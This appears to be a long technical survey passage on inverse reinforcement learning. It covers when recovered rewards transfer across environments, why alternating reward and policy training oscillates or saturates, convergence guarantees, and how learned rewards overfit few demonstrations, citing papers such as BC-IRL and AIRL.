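### Ambiguity that does no harm

Exogenous variables such as the weather leave part of the reward undetermined however many experts are observed, but this does not matter while nobody can influence those variables. Rolland and colleagues therefore prove a weaker condition for transfer to a particular third environment. Every reward that fits the first two experts produces the optimal policy in the third environment if and only if demonstrations there would not narrow down the reward any further.

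They tested this on a grid with wind, which has 400 states because each state includes the wind's direction. The reward was still ambiguous after they used experts from four different wind distributions, and further experts gave no more information, but a recovered reward gave the optimal policy under an unseen distribution. In a model of company investment with random productivity, the rank was 552, below the required 799, but the transfer condition still held for a third environment with far larger shocks. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of three known features, related to sales, capital and investment, two experts were enough to determine the weights exactly.

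### Environments that differ only slightly

An exact rank condition is unreliable on real data because estimation errors tend to raise a matrix to its highest possible rank. Two identical environments may therefore appear to pass if their transition probabilities are estimated from separate samples. Rolland and colleagues instead require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated matrix to exceed a threshold. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the truth, the threshold is ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where k is the number of actions. With five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.028. This test still assumes that the learner knows the experts' exact policies.

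*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how much can go wrong without that knowledge. Its example has two states and two actions, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, this probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every positive β.

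The reversed reward, which is −1 in state 1, fits the first expert perfectly because neither reward gives that expert any reason to prefer one action. If β is 0.01, the second expert would take the special action about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and about 50.2% under the reversed reward. Telling these rates apart reliably would take roughly 200,000 recorded choices in that state. Under new dynamics that give the agent real control over where it goes, a policy trained on the reversed reward falls about 4.81 short of the best possible regularised return.

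Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how different two environments are by the principal angles between the environments' families of shaping terms. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a member of one family and a member of the other. Each later angle is the smallest between members at right angles to those already chosen. The first angle is always zero, because both families contain the constants. The second, θ₂, is zero exactly when the rank condition fails. In the example, θ₂ shrinks in proportion to β, so it shows how close the condition is to failing, which the rank alone does not.

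Their main theorem says how well a reward transfers if it nearly fits both experts. Suppose each expert's policy comes within ε̂ of the best regularised return under the learned reward. Then, in any environment with the same states and actions, the policy that is optimal for the learned reward loses at most

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂ / 2)]

of the true regularised return. Here η and σ are constants that depend on the regularisation (the entropy bonus, in the usual case), and σ also depends on the set of possible rewards and the environments.

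The proof first uses the fact that each expert is nearly optimal for the learned reward. This reward is therefore within √(2ε̂/σ) of one that differs from the true reward only by shaping in that expert's environment. The learned reward then lies in two bands, one for each expert, which cross at the angle θ₂. Ignoring constants, every point where they overlap is within √(2ε̂/σ) / sin(θ₂/2) of the true reward. Finally, the loss in a new environment is at most the square of this distance divided by 2η. When the bands are nearly parallel, their overlap is long, so the learned reward can be far from the true one. The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2) in the loss bound is 2 when θ₂ is a right angle and about 400 when it is 0.1 radians.

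The theorem assumes finite sets of states and actions. Every policy must visit every state with at least some minimum frequency, and the regularisation must make the experts give every action a positive probability. The experts must also be optimal for one shared reward, although an extension allows some error here. The constants in the bound can be enormous. With entropy regularisation, rewards between −1 and 1, two actions, a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, two of the factors alone multiply to about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the result as worst-case. It is more useful for understanding what makes transfer difficult than for deciding how many demonstrations to collect.

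A second theorem shows that a reward learned from a single expert transfers approximately to environments whose largest principal angle with the original is small, which holds if the transition probabilities are close enough. This helps explain why an entangled reward can still work after a slight change in friction but fail badly when somebody crosses the motor wires.

In their experiment, two experts crossed a windy grid, one with a north wind and the other with an east wind. Stronger wind increased θ₂, and the learned rewards then transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with permuted actions. The experiment used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations per expert, far more than most robotics projects could collect.

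### A claim from random matrices

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are much more optimistic about learning from one environment. They claim that, for state-only rewards and a discount factor close to 1, AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant exactly when P − I has rank n − 1. Here n is the number of states, P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the optimal policy, averaged over its actions, and I is the identity matrix.

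Since P is usually unknown, Zhang and colleagues model each of its rows as a random draw from a flat Dirichlet distribution, in which every way of dividing the probability among the n next states is equally likely. P − I has one singular value of zero, and as n grows, the others lie within roughly n^(−1/4) of 1. The rank condition therefore holds with high probability, and simulations with 900 and 2,500 states support this. They conclude that poor transfer comes from the variance of the reinforcement learning algorithm, not from AIRL's design.

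The random model is a strong assumption because it lets the agent jump from any state to any other, whereas a walking robot's next position is always close to its current one. An extension allows for obstacles, but only if they change a small part of the matrix. In a simulated maze, the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers became wider.

A more basic problem is that P averages over the actions. In the environment that Kim and colleagues describe, every action leads to every state with equal probability. All entries of P are therefore 1/n, so P − I has rank n − 1 and the condition holds. But the expert's behaviour there gives no information about the reward, so the condition cannot be sufficient. The proof shows that a potential must be constant if its shaping term is zero in every state. It does not show that the shaping term itself must be constant, which the result requires.

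The singular values near 1 come from subtracting the identity matrix, so they don't measure the agent's influence on its surroundings. Suppose instead that two actions each have independent random rows. The difference between their transition matrices then typically has rank n − 1, which satisfies the correct condition of Cao and colleagues, but its largest singular value is only about 2.8/√n, or 0.06 with 2,500 states. The reward therefore remains identifiable in principle but becomes harder to estimate as these environments grow.

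### Choosing where to collect demonstrations

If different environments reveal different parts of the reward, the choice of environments matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study a learner that picks environments from a fixed set and asks for a demonstration in each. For every environment, the algorithm calculates how much each possible change in the reward would change the optimal policy there. After a warm-up that cycles through the whole set, it picks the environment that would reveal the most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward.

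After the warm-up, the bound on the worst loss across the set shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many demonstrations, the bound falls by a factor of about 100, compared with 10 in the analysis by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward can be identified from the set, not on how many environments the set contains.

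The guarantee has a coverage requirement: the warm-up must provide enough information about every part of the reward that the set of environments can reveal. Unlike the earlier theorem, it doesn't need every policy to visit every state. Parts of the reward that no environment in the set reveals may cause additional loss in an environment outside it, and more demonstrations within the set cannot reduce that loss.

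Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments. When some environments in the set differed from each other more than others did, the loss was 0.136 for the full algorithm, which actively chooses environments, compared with 0.196 for cycling through the set and 0.244 for IRL in a single environment. Copying the expert's actions from one environment gave 0.200, so learning a reward from a single environment did worse than learning no reward. When the ten environments were all about equally different from each other, active choice made little difference (0.029 against 0.032).

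Skipping the warm-up gave the best result, 0.126, although the guarantee relies on the warm-up. In a second experiment with 100 mazes, the version without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of cycling with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes whose goals were unreachable. An expert in an open maze of this kind wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than another.

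### Coupled estimation for a known target

Sometimes an engineer knows where the reward will be used and already has data from there, but none of it comes from an expert. For example, a hospital might have records of how its patients respond to treatment, while the expert doctors work elsewhere. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to use such data. The modular method estimates the reward from the expert's environment and then solves the target problem with that reward. The coupled method does both at once.

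Both avoid the shaping ambiguity by assuming that the average reward in each state is known under some chosen policy, for instance the reward for giving no treatment. This determines the n numbers, one per state, that one expert leaves undetermined. If the assumed values are wrong, the error acts as shaping in the expert's environment and doesn't change the best policy there, but it can change the best policy in the target environment.

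The advantage of coupling is statistical. The reward estimate comes from an equation that the fitted function never satisfies exactly. In the modular method, a small error in satisfying this equation changes the target equation in proportion to the error's size. The coupled method adds a correction that cancels this effect to first order, leaving only much smaller terms. The correction cannot fix errors in the estimated transition probabilities.

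For both methods, Hao and colleagues prove that the squared error in the target's Q-function shrinks at least as fast as 1/√m when both datasets grow in proportion to m. The bound on the policy's loss shrinks as the square root of that rate, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Both datasets must cover the states and actions that the optimal target policy visits, and the candidate functions must include the true ones. The main analysis also assumes that the expert's policy is known.

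They tested both methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 expert episodes and 25,000 target episodes. At the lowest target temperature, coupling reduced the squared error in the target's state values from 83.38 to 6.74. But the policy's loss fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, because a policy depends on the differences between actions, and much of the error didn't affect those differences. Coupling is therefore more useful for estimating how well a policy will do than for finding a good one.

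An engineer with one environment and no such known reward can still choose a reward to plan with. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) plan with the average of a bounded set of rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, this minimises the average loss over the set, but it does not make the true reward any more identifiable.

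### Pooling different agents

*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studies many agents who share an environment but have different rewards, such as commuters on one rail network. Each commuter uses only a few stations, so running IRL separately on each commuter's trips would lack data about the other stations. The method assumes that the agents' log-odds of choosing each action are combinations of a few shared patterns.

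Suppose there is only one pattern. At station A, two commuters have log-odds of 1 and 2 in favour of the express train, so the second commuter's preferences are twice as strong. If the first has log-odds of 0.5 at station B, the second should have log-odds of 1 there, even if nobody has seen that commuter at B.

The coverage requirement follows the same logic. An agent need not visit every state, but the agents who visit each state must together exhibit all the shared patterns. More precisely, any error consistent with the low-rank assumption must change the predicted behaviour somewhere in the data. Tran and colleagues then prove finite-sample bounds on the errors in the agents' policies, both in the original environment and under new dynamics. In an example that meets the condition, the loss in the new environment shrinks to zero as the data grow, even though the agents visit states there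 that they never visited in the original.

Pooling doesn't remove the shaping ambiguity, because all the agents face the same dynamics. The method again assumes a known average reward in each state. The low-rank assumption is an approximation, and it doesn't follow from the rewards being combinations of a few features.

In tests in three domains, including the recommender-system simulator RecSim, the method recovered rewards in unvisited states better than the baselines. Its running time grew as N^0.21, where N is the number of agents, so doubling N adds about 16%. With 128 agents it was up to 13 times faster than GenPQR, which solves a separate problem for each agent. This speed comes from a shortcut that the theorems do not cover, but Tran and colleagues found that it made little or no difference to the recovered rewards.

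### Neural rewards

Most of these results concern tables or linear functions. Rolland and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Zhang and colleagues all work with finite state spaces, in which a reward is a list of numbers. The uniqueness results still matter for networks, because if two experts determine the reward, any network that fits both exactly, in every state and for every action, must compute the true reward up to a constant. But a real network fits the experts only approximately, and only where there are data.

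Villin and colleagues require a reward that is linear in known features, and their experiments use one feature for each state and each action. They suggest using the last hidden layer of a network as the features, but have not tested this. The guarantee would then depend on whether features learned in a few environments can express the true reward in others.

The bounds of Hao and colleagues apply to any finite collection of functions, and networks with limited-precision weights technically form one. For networks with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each, the logarithm of the number of possible networks is about 222,000. With two such networks and 250,000 source transitions, the square-root term in the bound is about 1.9 before it is multiplied by large constants, so the bound is too loose to be useful. Tran and colleagues go furthest in practice, using networks for their shared patterns when states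 are continuous, but their theorems cover only finite state spaces.

None of these proofs covers the alternating loop that trains most deep IRL methods. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove convergence for an algorithm that solves the reinforcement learning problem almost completely before each change to the reward, and returns the average of all the rewards it produced. The alternating loop usually doesn't solve the problem that fully between reward changes or return an average of the rewards.

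## Why alternating reward and policy updates can fail to settle

The proofs so far cover which rewards fit an expert, but not whether training reaches one of them. The alternating loop may never do so, even with unlimited data, because each update changes the target of the next. The loop is a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The problem appears even in a version with only two adjustable numbers.

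### A game with two numbers

Suppose the expert always stands at position 0 on a line, the policy stands at θ, and the reward is r(x) = ψx. The policy earns ψθ and the expert earns 0. The policy update increases ψθ, so it moves θ in the direction ψ. The reward update increases the expert's lead, 0 − ψθ, so it moves ψ in the direction −θ. Both updates stop only at θ = ψ = 0.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) analyses this example for a family of GAN losses and proves that training with infinitely small steps never reaches the solution unless it starts there. The squared distance from the solution, θ² + ψ², changes at the rate 2θψ + 2ψ(−θ) = 0, so θ and ψ move in a circle around it.

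If training starts with the policy at θ = 1 and the slope at ψ = 0, the slope turns negative and pushes the policy to the left. When the policy reaches 0, the slope is at its steepest, −1, so the policy overshoots and continues to −1. Then the same thing happens in the other direction.

A quarter of the way round the circle, the policy imitates the expert perfectly, but the reward is then −x, which gives position −5 a higher score than the expert's position. Someone who stopped training there would measure perfect imitation but keep a reward that pushes any new policy trained on it left forever.

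Real training takes steps of some finite size h. If both players update simultaneously, each using the other's old value, then

θ_new = θ + hψ and ψ_new = ψ − hθ,

and the squared distance grows by a factor of 1 + h² per step. With h = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 1.005. That makes 1.64 after 100 steps and about 145 after 1,000. Smaller steps only slow this down. With h = 0.1, each full circle takes about 63 steps and increases the distance by 37%, while with h = 0.01 it takes about 628 steps and increases the distance by 3%.

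Alternating updates do better. The policy moves first, and the reward then responds to the new position:

θ_new = θ + hψ and ψ_new = ψ − hθ_new.

Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, found a quantity that these updates leave unchanged, which in this game is θ² + ψ² + hθψ. With h = 0.1 and the same starting point, the distance therefore stays between about 0.976 and 1.026. The updates stay bounded without converging for any step size smaller than 2, and diverge above that.

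Mescheder and colleagues also tried different learning speeds for the two players. This did not make the example converge, but certain penalties on the discriminator did. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) repeats the analysis for a newer loss that compares real and generated samples in pairs, and finds that without a penalty the parameters still circle instead of converging.

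The example depends on all the expert's data being at a single point. Mescheder and colleagues cite an earlier proof that GAN training converges when both distributions are spread over the whole space, provided training starts near the equilibrium and takes small enough steps. But they add that the problem becomes badly conditioned when the data lie close to a lower-dimensional surface. Robot demonstrations probably resemble the second case, since a walking robot's joints move together in a few patterns.

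### Averaging over the circle

The alternating updates never settle, but the average slope does. The policy's position after T steps equals its starting position plus h times the sum of the slopes. The average slope is therefore (θ_T − θ_0) / (hT), which is at most about 0.2 after 100 steps and 0.02 after 1,000.

*On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (Nan, Iyengar and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for games in which each player assigns probabilities to a finite list of strategies. If some equilibrium gives every strategy a positive probability, then under alternating updates with a small constant step, the averaged strategies approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/T, compared with the known rate of 1/√T for simultaneous updates. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 10 times as many updates if they alternate and 100 times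 as many if they are simultaneous.

IRL has the same mathematical form if the reward is a table and the policy player chooses an occupancy measure directly, because the expected reward is then linear in each. Policy networks do not choose occupancy measures directly. Averaging the weights of several networks also doesn't average their outputs, so the result does not justify averaging the reward network's weights.

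### When the discriminator separates the data perfectly

Early in training, the policy's behaviour may barely overlap with the expert's. Suppose the expert is at 0 and the policy is at 3, and the discriminator is

D(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(k(x − 1.5))),

where k controls its steepness. The classification loss is 2 log(1 + exp(−1.5k)), which falls from 0.40 at k = 1 to 0.0000006 at k = 10. Training therefore keeps making the discriminator steeper.

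GAIL trains a discriminator to estimate the probability D that a sample came from the expert, and a common choice of reward for the policy is −log(1 − D). Suppose the expert is at x = 0, the policy is at x = 3, and D = 1/(1 + e^(k(x − 1.5))), where a larger k separates the two more sharply. If the policy moves from 3 to 2.9, its reward rises by about 0.019 when k = 1 but by only about 0.0000005 when k = 10, although with k = 10 it would receive about 15 if it reached the expert. A reinforcement learning algorithm has to estimate such gains from noisy trajectories, so the better classifier gives a much less useful reward, a problem called discriminator saturation.

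AIRL's formula, log D − log(1 − D), avoids the flat region here because it equals the straight line −k(x − 1.5). But a network does not have to learn a straight line. A function that outputs 15 near the expert and −15 everywhere else has the same loss, because the loss depends only on the outputs at 0 and 3. The policy would then earn the same reward at 3, 2 and 1, so the reward would not guide it toward the expert.

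In *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis argue that sharp peaks like this around the expert's data are the main source of optimisation trouble in off-policy GAIL, which reuses data from earlier policies. They attribute the peaks to a discriminator that overfits, in the worst case by using features unrelated to the task. However, they got by far their best results with −log(1 − D), the formula that saturates, in a method that also penalises steep discriminators, so the formula alone doesn't determine whether training fails.

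Some reward formulas can produce extremely large values. Arumugam, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Reparameterized Variational Divergence Minimization for Stable Imitation*, tested versions of the adversarial game that minimise other distances between the expert's and the policy's distributions. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the standard recipe from GANs gives a reward of exp(v − 1), where v is the discriminator's raw output. As v rises from 5 to 15, the reward rises from about 55 to 1.2 million. With this recipe and a related one, training crashed in every environment they tried because the policy gradients exploded. They note that a GAN's generator learns by backpropagation through the discriminator, whereas a policy learns from the reward values, so a recipe that works for images can fail in imitation learning.

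### When it cannot separate the data at all

If training succeeds, the reward can vanish. The solution of the two-number game has a slope of zero, just as a converged GAIL discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

GAIL's discriminator may not settle at 0.5, however. *C-GAIL* (Luo, Pearce and colleagues, 2024) models GAIL's training as a system of differential equations and shows that perfect imitation is not an equilibrium when GAIL includes its usual entropy bonus. When the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, its reward doesn't favor the expert's actions, but the bonus still rewards randomness, so the policy drifts away from the expert's.

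For example, suppose there is one state, and the expert takes one action 80% of the time and a second action 20% of the time. With the reward −log(1 − D) and an entropy weight of 0.1, the two effects balance when the learner takes the first action about 76% of the time. At that point, the best discriminator outputs about 0.51 for the first action and 0.45 for the second. The first action's reward is higher by 0.115, which is the entropy weight times the log of the learner's odds of taking the first action.

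With an entropy bonus, GAIL's equilibrium does contain a reward, which is the learner's log-probability scaled down and shifted by a constant. In new environments, this reward has the same weakness as AIRL's unrestricted solution, because it only favours the actions that were common in training.

Luo and colleagues make perfect imitation an equilibrium by adding control terms to the training equations. They prove that training then converges from any sufficiently close starting point, but only in a simplified setting where an action has no effect beyond the next step. The control term for the policy also uses the expert's exact action probabilities, which a learner doesn't have. Their practical method instead adds a regularisation term to the loss, and it reduced oscillation on five simulated robot tasks. But even if this method worked perfectly, it would produce a good policy and a discriminator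 that always outputs 0.5, so it helps with imitation but not with learning a reward.

### How the policy's learner falls behind

In the two-number game, the policy responds immediately to the current slope. A real policy usually learns through a critic, a network that estimates the value of each action. The critic updates its estimates using the latest reward and its own earlier estimates, so they lag behind changes in the reward.

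Suppose a robot can stay in a loop that earns a reward of 1 per step, and the discount factor is 0.99. The loop's value is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If a reward update then cuts the reward to 0.5 per step, the true value falls to 50, but after one full round of critic updates the critic's estimate is still 0.5 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.5. Each further round removes 1% of the remaining error, so halving the error takes 69 rounds. If the reward changes again after ten rounds, the policy is still largely optimizing an old reward.

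Blondé and colleagues note that the critic in ordinary reinforcement learning already has a moving target, because it learns from its own changing estimates. A learned reward also changes during training, which gives the target a second reason to move. They also show that errors in the reward accumulate over the steps of an episode, which makes the value estimates noisier, especially with a high discount factor.

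Reusing old data adds another delay. Off-policy methods store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so they need much less interaction with the environment. The algorithm that Blondé and colleagues study recalculates the reward of each sampled transition with the latest reward network, which keeps the rewards up to date. But the discriminator learns to separate the expert from a mixture of past policies, and this mixture may not represent the current policy well.

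In the two-number game, a longer delay makes the swings grow faster. Simultaneous updates are equivalent to alternating updates in which the reward update uses a position that is one step old. With h = 0.1, this one-step delay makes the swings grow by about 0.5% per step. If the position is five steps old, they eventually grow by about 2.2% per step. Over 100 steps, those rates multiply the swings by 1.64 and nearly 9, respectively.

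A replay buffer can also steady training because it mixes data from several past policies. Blondé and colleagues observe that two successive mixtures share most of their policies and may therefore change less than the policy does, although small random samples from them can still differ a lot. Old data also keep the reward fitted to early mistakes, which matters if a new policy will later train on that reward.

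Blondé and colleagues tested two methods of rescaling the critic's targets to deal with changing rewards. Neither improved on the baseline, and both made performance significantly worse in Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated walking tasks. They attribute this to the running averages used for rescaling, which contain old rewards and so slow the critic down when it needs to change quickly.

### Convergence theorems for IRL

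The two-number game can fail to settle even if the policy learner finds the best position after every reward update. If positions are limited to the range from −1 to 1, the best position is 1 when the slope is positive and −1 when it is negative. With h = 0.1 and a starting slope of 0.05, the next reward update changes the slope to −0.05, and the policy moves from 1 to −1. The following update returns the slope to 0.05, and the cycle repeats, with the reward changing only slightly each time while the policy jumps from one end of the range to the other.

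The entropy bonus of maximum-entropy IRL removes these jumps. The policy spreads over the range with a density proportional to exp(ψx), and its average position is about ψ/3 when the slope is small. Each reward update subtracts about 0.1 × ψ/3 from the slope, so a slope of 1 shrinks to about 0.035 after 100 updates. In the limit, the policy still imitates the expert poorly, because it is uniform over the range while the expert stands still at 0. Convergence therefore doesn't show that the reward class was adequate, since a linear reward can only make the policy match the expert's average position.

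Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, use this property of the entropy bonus to prove convergence for a single-loop algorithm, which makes one policy improvement and one reward update per round. They identify the gap between the current policy and the best policy for the current reward as the source of instability. Their proof bounds the resulting error in the soft Q-function:

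new error ≤ γ × old error + 2L × (change in the reward's parameters),

where L limits how fast the optimal soft Q-function can change with those parameters. If every reward update has size δ, the error settles at no more than 2Lδ / (1 − γ), which is 200Lδ for a discount factor of 0.99. The reward must therefore move slowly compared with the policy.

One method makes the reward's step size proportional to K^(−σ), where K is the total number of rounds, fixed in advance, and σ is between 0 and 1. With σ = 1/2, a run of 10,000 rounds uses steps 1/100 of the base value. With this σ, two quantities, averaged over the run, shrink in proportion to 1/√K: the largest difference in log-probability between the current policy and the best policy for the current reward, and the squared gradient of the likelihood.

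The theorem requires a reward whose gradient with respect to its parameters is bounded and changes smoothly. Some neural networks meet this condition, but standard ReLU networks don't, because their gradients change abruptly. The algorithm must also compute the soft Q-function of each policy exactly, and the influence of the starting state must fade quickly under every policy. In practice, Zeng and colleagues replace the exact calculation with a few approximate steps, which the theorem does not cover.

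They prove that the policy keeps up with the learned reward and that the likelihood eventually stops improving. If the reward is non-linear, the likelihood may stop improving at a point that isn't the best fit, so the theorem does not guarantee that the policy matches the expert. If the reward is linear in known features, the likelihood has no such points, and the algorithm approaches the best fit. In both cases, the algorithm may not recover the true reward, because a reward and its shaped version have exactly the same likelihood.

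*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to ReLU networks with one very wide hidden layer. It also replaces exact policy evaluation with a single critic update per round, using a separate step size for the critic. The main idea is that the weights of a very wide network barely need to change from their random starting values to fit the data. Near those values, the network is almost linear in its weights, so suboptimal local maxima disappear in the limit of infinite width.

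Convergence is slow. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−8) steps, so halving the error takes 256 times as many. Part of the error depends on the width of the network and shrinks only in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the width, so halving this part takes 16 times as many hidden units. The analysis covers a network that behaves like a linear reward over random features, so it leaves out much of the feature learning that motivated deep IRL.

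Zhang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that their algorithm can recover the true reward, but their final result bounds only the difference in likelihood between the true and learned rewards. A small difference means both predict the expert's actions about equally well. The result assumes that the true reward of some action is known, which can help with the shaping ambiguity. But two rewards can differ greatly where the expert's choices barely depend on them, as in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's example with the reversed reward.

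The bound on the amount of data is also suspect. For 1,000 hidden units, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 0.07 demonstrations. The proof applies a standard inequality for averages to the fitted reward as if that reward didn't depend on the data, so the bound doesn't account for overfitting, which a data requirement should rule out.

Their experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, whereas the theory assumes infinite width. The algorithm still imitated well from a single demonstration, scoring 5,075 in HalfCheetah compared with 3,255 for GAIL and 5,098 for the expert. These are scores of the policy in its training environment. This team and Zeng and colleagues both left AIRL out of their imitation comparisons because it did poorly even after a lot of tuning. This suggests AIRL is hard to train, though each team was promoting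 a rival method.

The theory for GAIL concerns only the policy. According to Luo and colleagues, earlier work proves that training reaches a stationary point, which may not be perfect imitation. They add that stronger results need assumptions such as linear dynamics or a strongly concave objective. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues note that two of these results, one for linear functions and one for neural networks, show that the policy becomes indistinguishable from the expert on average but do not address whether the reward is right.

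### Removing the loop

Another response is to train each network once, against a fixed target, instead of alternating between reward and policy updates. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first train a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, to imitate the expert. Under the maximum-entropy model with a uniform reference policy, the gradient of the expert's log-probability with respect to the action is proportional to the gradient of the soft Q-function. They fit a Q-function to these gradients, estimate the state values from it, and then calculate the reward from the Bellman equation.

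Chen and colleagues report training two to three times faster than the fastest baselines in most settings, with rewards that are as good or better. Removing the loop solves the stability problem but does not make the reward any more identifiable. Action gradients only show how actions compare within a state, so they leave one unknown number per state, the same ambiguity that Cao and colleagues describe. The method estimates this number in a separate stage, and the expert's action probabilities alone cannot confirm the estimate.

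## Small experiments that show a reward memorising its demonstrations

Even if training converges perfectly, it finds the reward that best fits the data, which can be a bad reward when there are few demonstrations. A problem with only one decision shows this.

### Three demonstrations and three actions

Suppose a robot chooses once between going left, going right and staying put. An expert demonstrates the task three times and chooses left, left and right. Under the maximum-entropy model, each action has probability exp(r(a)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r) over the three actions. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations is therefore

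L = 2r(left) + r(right) − 3 log Z.

Its derivative with respect to each reward is the number of times the expert chose the action minus the number of times the model predicts:

- for left, 2 − 3π(left)
- for right, 1 − 3π(right)
- for stay, 0 − 3π(stay).

The derivatives for left and right are zero at probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, which puts r(left) above r(right) by log 2, or about 0.69. The derivative for staying is negative at every finite value of r(stay), so lowering r(stay) always improves the fit, and training slowly drives it towards minus infinity. Once r(stay) is far below the other two rewards, ten times as many updates widen the gap by only about log 10, or 2.3.

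Three demonstrations are very weak evidence about staying. An expert who goes left half the time, right 30% of the time and stays 20% of the time would produce three demonstrations without staying about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). For this expert, the true reward for staying is only 0.92 below that for going left. The fitted reward for staying has no lower limit, because maximum likelihood treats an action missing from the demonstrations as one the expert strongly dislikes. A robot that later planned with this reward would accept almost any other bad outcome to avoid staying put. A penalty on rewards of large magnitude would keep r(stay) finite, but the strength of the penalty would then determine its value.

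### What a network does between the data points

If each state in a task with many states has its own reward parameter, training lowers the reward of any state that only the learner visits, just as it did for staying. A state that neither the learner nor the demonstrator visits receives no gradient.

A network complicates this because its states share weights, so raising the reward in one state also changes it in others. The architecture largely determines how far each change spreads. Suppose the expert visited positions 0 and 2 on a line, the learner visited position 5, and the reward network adds a bell-shaped bump of height 1 at each position the expert visited. If the bumps have a standard deviation of 1, position 1 scores 1.21, slightly more than the 1.14 at the demonstrated positions. If the standard deviation is 0.3, position 1 scores about 0.01. Both networks separate the expert from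 the learner almost perfectly, but they assign very different rewards to position 1.

Once the learner starts visiting position 1, a network with narrow bumps achieves a higher likelihood because it can lower the reward there without lowering it at 0 and 2. This also makes it memorise more. Some methods arbitrarily select one of the rewards that fit the data. Lazzati and Metelli call these methods overly optimistic and note that they often fail to generalise.

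### Judging a reward by the policy it trains

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute this problem to the maximum-entropy objective and replace it. Behavioural cloning (BC) trains a policy to copy the expert's actions directly. BC-IRL uses the same measure of copying error to train the reward.

Each round starts with an ordinary policy update on the current reward:

θ′ = θ + α E[Σ_t G_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)],

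where θ is the policy's parameters, α is the learning rate and G_t is the discounted sum of learned rewards after step t. The new parameters θ′ depend on the reward's parameters ψ through G_t. The algorithm then measures how far the new policy's actions are from the expert's in the demonstrated states,

loss(ψ) = E_expert[(π_θ′(s) − a)²],

and uses the chain rule to calculate how a change in ψ would have changed θ′, and hence the loss. This is what differentiating through the policy update means. The reward then moves in the direction that would have made the policy a better imitator.

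BC-IRL differs from maximum-entropy IRL in how it treats states that only the learner visits. Maximum-entropy IRL lowers the reward of these states because the expert never went there. BC-IRL raises the reward of such a state if a higher reward would have moved the policy's actions closer to the expert's. The reward in these states can therefore guide the policy back towards the task.

Szot and colleagues use PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, and make one policy update per reward update, starting from the previous policy. The method cannot use algorithms such as soft actor-critic, which update the policy from value estimates rather than directly from the reward.

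BC-IRL would not fix the one-step problem, because a policy that makes left, left and right as likely as possible never stays put. A reward that trains such a policy still has to discourage staying. Any advantage of BC-IRL must come from what happens away from the demonstrated paths.

### Four demonstrations of a moving point

Szot and colleagues first tested this on a point that moves on a plane for five steps and should finish at the centre. They gave each method four demonstrations, one from each corner. After 5 million steps of reward learning, they froze the reward and trained a new policy on it for another 5 million steps, using starting positions that did not overlap with the old ones.

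The comparison included AIRL, guided cost learning and f-IRL, which calculates its reward gradient from the states that the expert and the learner visit. It also included an exact version of maximum-entropy IRL, which divides the plane into a grid to compute Z without sampling. The table gives the squared distance to the goal at the end of an episode, averaged over three training runs.

| Method | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, original starts | New policy, new starts |
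|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| AIRL | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| Exact maximum-entropy IRL | none | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

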